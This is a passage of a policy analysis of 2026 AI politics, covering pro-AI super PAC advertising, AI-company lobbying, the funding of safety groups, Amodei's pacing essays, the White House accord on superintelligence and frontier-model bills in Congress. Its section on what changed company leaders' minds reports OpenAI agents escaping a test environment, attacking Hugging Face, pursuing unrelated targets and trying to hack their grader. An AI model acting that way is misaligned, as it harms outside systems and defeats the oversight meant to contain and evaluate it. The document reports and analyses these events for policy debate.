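Other advertisements, like the ICE one against Bores, also avoided the subject their funders cared about. In December 2025 American Mission ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who went on to win his primary, calling him a "Trump conservative". Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, found that the advertisement did not mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment".

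Advertisers talk about whatever they think will move voters, and in 2026 voters cared more about immigration or Trump than about federal preemption. No law requires an advertisement to mention its funders' real concern, and for years unions and oil companies have run advertisements that don't.

The advertisement about Palantir damages the debate about AI. A Democrat who disliked ICE and saw it had no reason to suspect that AI investors, including a founder of Palantir, had paid for it. One former Palantir employee said that people like them "wouldn't suspect" this. Viewers therefore could not consider the funders' interests when judging the message, and they heard no argument about AI that Bores could answer. Politicians, however, know why the money was spent, and can conclude that supporting AI regulation is dangerous even though voters barely heard about it during the election.

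The nonprofit Build American AI discusses AI policy in its advertisements, but the public can't find out who funded it. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center accused the super PACs American Mission and Think Big of sending more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). If the accusation is right, the super PACs' filings show who gave the money but not who finally received it.

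In November 2026 the Democratic National Committee presented a rule for its next presidential primary. To take part in official debates, candidates will have to promise to denounce outside groups' advertisements that support them or attack a rival. Libnanews reports that the rule will not cover advertisements that deal only with policy, so a group like Build American AI could keep advertising as before. A simpler remedy would be to name an advertisement's largest donors and their industry on screen, which would have let viewers of the ICE advertisement judge it for themselves.

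### Federal lobbying

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million in federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia between July and September 2026. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that this was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025. The three companies had spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

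The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, less than POGO's total of $7.5 million. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not obviously explain an extra $1.7 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. By either count, each company spent a record amount that quarter.

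These sums are small compared with election spending. The two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores primary alone, nearly three times POGO's total for the quarter. Older technology companies also spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first three months of 2026 and Alphabet spent $4.1 million, according to the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the industry's influence.

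The spending supports differing policy goals. Anthropic's filing listed export controls on chips, AI provisions in a children's safety bill, and a bill to make data centres pay for their own electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, security tests for frontier models, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share safety information. The filings list the subjects and offices lobbied but not what a company asked for, so they don't show whether it wanted a bill strengthened, weakened or defeated.

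Public First, which supports AI regulation, spent more on the 2026 midterms than Leading the Future did, by their own or reported totals. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", a common view in 2025 that the 2026 figures don't support. It would be more accurate to say that both sides rely on money from the AI industry, and that people without a stake in an AI company have very little campaign money.

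### Briefings, campaigns and data centres

Groups that cannot pay for many advertisements try to reach legislators in person. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, writes to members of parliament without an introduction, asks for a meeting, explains why some experts fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to support a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI also drafts bills and has used the same approach with the US Congress.

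These briefings make legislators less dependent on companies for information, though ControlAI has its own view to promote. A legislator who hears from both sides can at least ask each about the other's claims. The signatures are weaker evidence of success, because a politician risks very little by supporting a statement but can lose donations or jobs in the district by voting for a bill. A better measure is how many signatories later sponsor or vote for a bill.

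Other campaigners address the public. The Irreplaceable campaign, for example, calls for a halt. This is easier to explain than a licensing scheme but harder to turn into a bill, because the drafters must still decide which systems to halt and how to check that they have stopped.

Local opponents of data centres have had the clearest results. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, and some disputes led to arrests and reported threats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both campaigned on unease about data centres.

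Protesters against data centres succeed partly because they don't need Congress to act. A data centre requires land, power and permits, and a city council can refuse some of these on its own. The council's decision is also binding, unlike nearly everything AI companies have promised since 2023. But most of the protesters are worried about bills, water and noise, not superintelligence, and a developer that one city turns away can build in another. Local restrictions might slow frontier training if enough places adopted them, though they would not make any particular model safer.

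### Who funds the safety groups

Many groups that work on catastrophic risk depend on a few rich donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and backs ControlAI. Many of the people involved belong to or have ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

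Several of them also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors. Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016, co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Critics make a similar charge against the nonprofits, which they say look independent but promote rules that benefit a company their donors own shares in.

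Anthropic replied that it had supported SB 53, which exempts startups from most of its requirements. The nonprofits can point to their disagreements with Anthropic. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, sponsored a version of SB 1047 that Anthropic would not support. The Future of Life Institute wants to ban superintelligence, and a ban would presumably cost Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, a great deal of money.

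Shared donors are a good reason to check a group's factual claims, and groups should disclose these donors whenever they testify. Shared donors can also influence which questions researchers study, as company funding does. But the accusation of capture fits some demands much better than others. A law that requires companies to publish a safety framework requires little new from Anthropic, which already has one, and may require more from a careless rival. A halt to frontier training would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. The accusation is strongest against Public First, which got half of its reported money from Anthropic and spent it in the same elections as a network funded by the president of OpenAI.

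## 2026: company leaders propose limits and sign a voluntary accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. By the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted Congress to let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model, and OpenAI's leaders wanted shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. Between those dates, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes neither of these measures.

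### What changed their minds

The first reason was that models had become stronger. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei took the model as proof that AI now matters to national strategy, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If this doesn't happen by then, he may have been wrong,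 or companies may have improved their safeguards in time.

Company staff also applied pressure. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers, along with Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Around the same time, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. Companies could ignore the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, most of whom worked elsewhere. Their own employees are harder to ignore because rivals would gladly hire them, as Greg Brockman found when OpenAI employees objected to his political donations.

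In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. He gave two other reasons, the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors, so it's unclear how much the resignation influenced him. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

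### The June essay: test models like aircraft

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws such as SB 53. Amodei's explanation in June was that nobody had known what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He said Anthropic had learned this from its own safety framework, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Now that the risks were clear, he wanted binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it:

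1. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
2. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
3. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.
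4. Developers would have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

This is closer to Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023, when he wanted models to pass safety tests before release, than to his letters on SB 1047 a year later, when Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. He also said stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

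With the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a framework on job losses. Amodei's ideas on jobs included insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if the losses prove large and lasting, income support funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also proposed that democracies share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder based its headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, on this proposal. The people Amodei thanked for comments on drafts included Brad Carson of Public First, the election network that Anthropic helps to fund.

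### The September essay and the replies

The June proposal would have controlled which models reach the public. On September 12 Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had three steps in mind:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They check whether the company does what it says, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
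2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this needs the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable" to those of its own risk assessors, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is a little generous, because bank supervisors work for a public authority that can punish the bank.

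Amodei also explained why he favoured slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, models were misbehaving in ways that researchers could study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

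That is a good argument about research, but the pause letter also proposed using the time to set up a regulator, shared protocols and outside audits. Legislators could have worked on all of these while GPT-4 was still the strongest model. Three and a half years later, the United States had no federal regulator for frontier models, and Amodei was arguing that laws take too long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his conclusion that companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route".

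Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Members of Congress asked for more. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, and wanted Amodei to give his estimate of the probability of doom. Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. Lieu's question was the best one asked in the three days after the essay because a company can answer it yes or no and an evaluator can test the answer.

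The US and Chinese governments, whose support Amodei most needed, were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Amodei had made that interpretation easy by pairing his call for cooperation with one for tighter controls on chips.

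### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

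1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside.
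4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They said "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that they would take these steps whether or not the law required them to.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty, and nothing in the text requires any company to slow down. The third layer is also weaker than it looks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also has no rule on who picks the auditor. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully approve a feeble control that works as designed. The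 nuclear operators' institute graded every plant on one scale so chief executives could see who was worst, but six auditors using six methods can't produce such a ranking.

The board committee has a similar limit. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

The 2025 study of the White House commitments made three recommendations for the next round of promises, and the accord follows one of them reasonably well.

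| Recommendation | The accord |
|---|---|
| State a precise goal and what would show that a company has reached it | Partly. A company either has a board committee and an auditor or it doesn't, but no one can say when controls are "robust". |
| Aim at particular companies or one layer of the industry | Mostly. The text addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, though Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. |
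| Let the public verify the result | No. The auditors report to the board, and no company has to publish anything. |

The study suggested that each company report publicly six months after signing, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027. The four layers have no deadlines of their own, so a company that has not yet hired an auditor is not late.

Two of the six have visibly acted on the third layer. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices, and that METR had published findings by November. OpenAI has announced that it will allow "at least some form" of embedded evaluators, in the words of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #197*). But Amodei and Altman had both promised this on September 12, before the accord existed.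 Letting evaluators into Meta or xAI would be better evidence that the accord had an effect, because their leaders had made no such promise.

The evaluators may also be getting less access than the companies offered. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. A company has a fair reason to hide an algorithm that would be valuable to competitors, but the same secrecy could hide the training practices that evaluators most need to see. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides what counts as a legitimate trade secret.

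The government has played a modest part. In August it started a voluntary security review of new models, but the terms were still unclear in mid-September. Hindustan Times reports that Trump was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, though he named no members and did not explain how it would work. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

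### Five principles for a law

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay on pacing, with an outline of federal legislation. Its five principles are:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer must assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It must disclose serious incidents to the public, but can show sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
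2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must admit outsiders with access like that of employees.
4. **A speed limit.** After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using that model to improve future ones.
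5. **Pacing.** Companies must meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The biggest change since June is that the law would apply before release. The June version let the government block deployment, which would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The EU's AI Act may have the same gap.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

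The effect of the risk assessments depends largely on who judges them. Mowshowitz doubts that a legislator could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and says Anthropic has shown how a company might game one. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate framework in addition to its existing safety policy. A company may sensibly promise less where a breach carries a fine, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but it does suggest that a law can end up enforcing the weaker of two documents.

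Anthropic was already taking some of these measures, but Amodei argued that legislation was still needed because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and only a law can make every company comply. He was a signatory of an accord that relies on self-regulation, though he had never described it as enough.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own memo. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, whereas Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast it improves. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

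A limit of this kind needs a measure of intelligence that rivals will accept. OpenAI has suggested the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A company can calculate perplexity easily and compare it over many years. But companies measure it before the later training that turns a text predictor into an agent, and it was agents that broke into Hugging Face. Two models with equal perplexity could differ a lot in what they can do.

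The four proposals of 2026 compare like this:

| | June essay | September essay | Accord | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Proposed law | Anthropic's promise and a plan for others | Promise by six companies | Proposed law and Anthropic's own measures |
| Outside check | Tests by an agency or licensed body | Embedded evaluators | An auditor or evaluator | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators |
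| Government can block | Release | Not specified | Nothing | Release, training and internal use |
| Limit on speed | None | To be agreed | None | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and safety thresholds |

### Sixty to 90 days, or 14

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, is hard to regulate because it has no obvious starting point. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, without controversy. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor in a way no human understands. Amodei thinks no company should allow that. A waiting period gives legislators a specific requirement to write into law. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make the period much longer.

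As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making future models more capable. It may lengthen the wait later.

Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

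In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was close to speechless at the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

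That figure assumes that all progress stops during each wait, which is too favourable to Anthropic. Its researchers can keep working, and can use older models. Suppose the newest model makes research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, people without it do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with it, so the wait costs

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. With *s* = 2, a 14-day wait costs seven days. Even that is probably too high, since METR's figure covers help from AI in general and older models could still supply some of it. Over Häggström's six generations, the total delay would be:

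| Length of each wait | Research goes 2 times as fast with the model | 10 times as fast | Research stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 76 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 324 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 486 days | 540 days |

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Ninety-day waits would add close to a year only once AI does most of the research, and 14-day waits would fall far short of that under any of these assumptions. At today's speeds, Anthropic's single six-week delay adds as much time as six of its 14-day waits.

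So Häggström is right that the 14-day delay matters little in itself, though it may be more useful as a trial of the rule. Anthropic can find out whether staff obey it, and evaluators can see how hard it is to police. The company can also use the new model for safety research during the wait. But Anthropic decides which of its models "advances the frontier", so it could avoid the wait by describing a release as a minor improvement.

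Häggström's other objection is moral. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's position fits the stag hunt, in which waiting 90 days makes sense only if others wait too. Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, are among those who want the leading developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this view.

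The disagreement would be easier to settle if Amodei said whether he would accept a global pause that included China. He gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A global pause would remove the first reason. If the other two are enough on their own, better verification and treaties will not change his mind, and he and Häggström disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

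Other critics doubt the tests more than the timetable. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think regulators can't judge models case by case, because scientists don't know how to determine what a model might later do. Official approval could then become "safety-washing". This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, but less so for the waiting period, which delays a dangerous model even if every test misses the danger.

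### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, objected from the other direction, calling the November plan obvious regulatory capture. He argued that assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can easily absorb, but that they would ruin businesses that build many small custom models.

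Sacks had a specific draft in mind. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and that a startup adapting an open model of that size would "presumably" be subject to all the rules. The article puts the training of frontier models such as Claude and Gemini at about 10²⁷ operations. If that figure is right, a threshold a hundred times higher could still cover them.

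Setting the threshold at the size of the largest current models would be risky because it would miss any developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing. The EU already presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so Anthropic's reported figure is not unusual.

Sacks has a better point about companies that adapt someone else's model, but drafters know how to deal with it. SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If Anthropic opposed a similar exemption in a federal bill, the accusation of capture would be much more convincing. A complete exemption for small models would be risky, because people can download some of them and strip out the safeguards.

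### The suspicion about money

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, ten weeks after the first pacing essay and eleven days before the second. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of the September essay. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary in Hot Air, argues that the outside auditors would come from a network of safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) dismisses Trump's view that no regulation is needed, and does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

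The financial evidence is mixed. Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day of the November essay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence of the cause, and a company that wanted to please investors would not normally announce a delay to its next product. OhmyNews reports that Anthropic owes more than $100 billion for computing and data centres, which makes delays expensive. Altman said on September 12 that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given the concerns about safety. Musk rents data centres to Anthropic, so he has reason both to stay on good terms with Amodei and to want him to keep training models.

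The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly restrain whichever company is ahead. Anthropic would give up part of its lead if it is ahead, but would gain time to catch up if it is behind. OhmyNews points out that the November essay followed Google's release of Gemini 4, which some reviewers rated above Claude at coding. The lead changes often, so neither situation is likely to last. Legislators could address the suspicion about auditors directly by having the government assign them and pay them from a levy on developers.

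### Whether Anthropic should be in the race

Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while competing to build ever stronger models. Mowshowitz objects that by competing, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and that even the safety practices it wants them to copy are far from adequate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with a safety culture that is strong relative to other developers' but still inadequate. On this view, Anthropic could probably make advanced AI safe if careful engineering is enough, but if the problem is harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

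Amodei's general answer is his "race to the top", the argument that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practices. OpenAI did copy the promise on evaluators within hours. Amodei admits that being at the front also speeds up the field. He concedes mistakes but says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. The six-week delay is an example.

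Amodei is less convincing on the pause. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Until February, the company's policy tied a pause to specific safeguards, so outsiders could argue about whether the conditions had been met. The new promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find out that he was wrong, which the essay doesn't explain.

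### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the November essay but did not believe that Anthropic would act on it. He cited a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block a model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock said it was the only federal bill the company had supported.

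Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and that some members of Congress would vote only for a bill that limited regulation somewhere. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that some of Amodei's ideas were too new to have become legislative language.

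The last explanation can account for embedded evaluators and speed limits, which Amodei had proposed only in September, but not for blocking dangerous models, which he had proposed in June without requiring that a catastrophe be imminent. On blocking models, the lobbyists were asking for less than their chief executive had already proposed in public. Mowshowitz concluded that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced state laws.

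Amodei has since said that passing as much of his outline as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong federal and state bills, and says he would love to be wrong. To test this, he proposed that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

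## 2026: bills in Congress, lawsuits and international calls for binding rules

When Charlie Bullock challenged Anthropic at the end of November to back a strong federal bill, Congress already had several bills on frontier models before it. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

### The White House framework

On March 20 the White House published a four-page list of 27 recommendations to Congress, which President Trump had ordered the previous December. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks wrote it, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists among its goals protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. The White House wanted existing agencies to oversee AI and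 the courts to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work.

The White House told Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these included laws regulating how companies develop models. The goals listed above do not include testing frontier models, so states would have lost their safety laws without a federal replacement.

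CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that the framework was only advice. Republicans also did not all want the same bill. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ten-year moratorium in 2025, had released her own draft. It shared most of the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and it would have repealed the legal shield for online platforms.

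### The Great American AI Act

The first detailed bipartisan plan came from two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue:

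1. Publish a safety framework and follow it.
2. Report critical safety incidents promptly.
3. Hire a licensed outside auditor to check both that the company follows its framework and that the framework is good enough.

The first two came almost unchanged from California's SB 53, including the reporting deadlines, but the maximum fine was $1 million per day instead of per violation. The third went beyond any state law because the draft would let an auditor fail a company's framework itself. Auditors in Illinois will check only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass by writing a weak one.

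The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI Safety Institute, would license the auditors. It would get $100 million a year and could pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, which might help it avoid the EU AI Office's staffing problem. Developers could choose among licensed firms, and the draft made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The plan's weak point is that an auditor's main reason to be strict would be the fear of losing its licence.

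In exchange, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and the draft would preserve general laws and ordinary lawsuits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named some of the laws the draft would displace, including the California training-data law that xAI had challenged in court. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

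On frontier safety, this was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium because states would have got a stricter federal rule in place of their own, but they would have got nothing in return on training data. Three years would also cover several generations of models, and only Congress could fix any gap in the federal rule.

Labor unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry groups opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors then split the bill up because it might otherwise have had to go through eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven pieces cleared the Science Committee in July but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

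### The proposals open in December

The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It was one of four main proposals for frontier models still open in early December.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Developers of the most advanced models | Companies earning $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing | Everyone |
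| What triggers government action | An imminent catastrophic risk | An unsafe model, in a sense not yet defined | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Any work on superintelligence |
| Who enforces it | Commerce Department, with licensed auditors | Commerce Department and federal courts | Department of Homeland Security | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
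| Whether states may go further | Not on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | Not on certain catastrophic risks | Presumably | Presumably |
| Supporters | Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing | No agreed text to support | ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety groups | Some employees of AI companies |
| Status | Trahan was rewriting it on December 1 | At a standstill since late September | Introduced July 23 | Introduced September 23 |

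**The FRONTIER Act** added an emergency power that the June draft's summary does not mention. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

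The secretary could use this power only against an imminent catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so officials would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's leaked October draft had the same limit, and critics objected to it there too.

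The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would protect a company from facing restrictions from several agencies at once, but if the commerce secretary chose not to act, no other federal official could. The bill also seems to conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security a similar power, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

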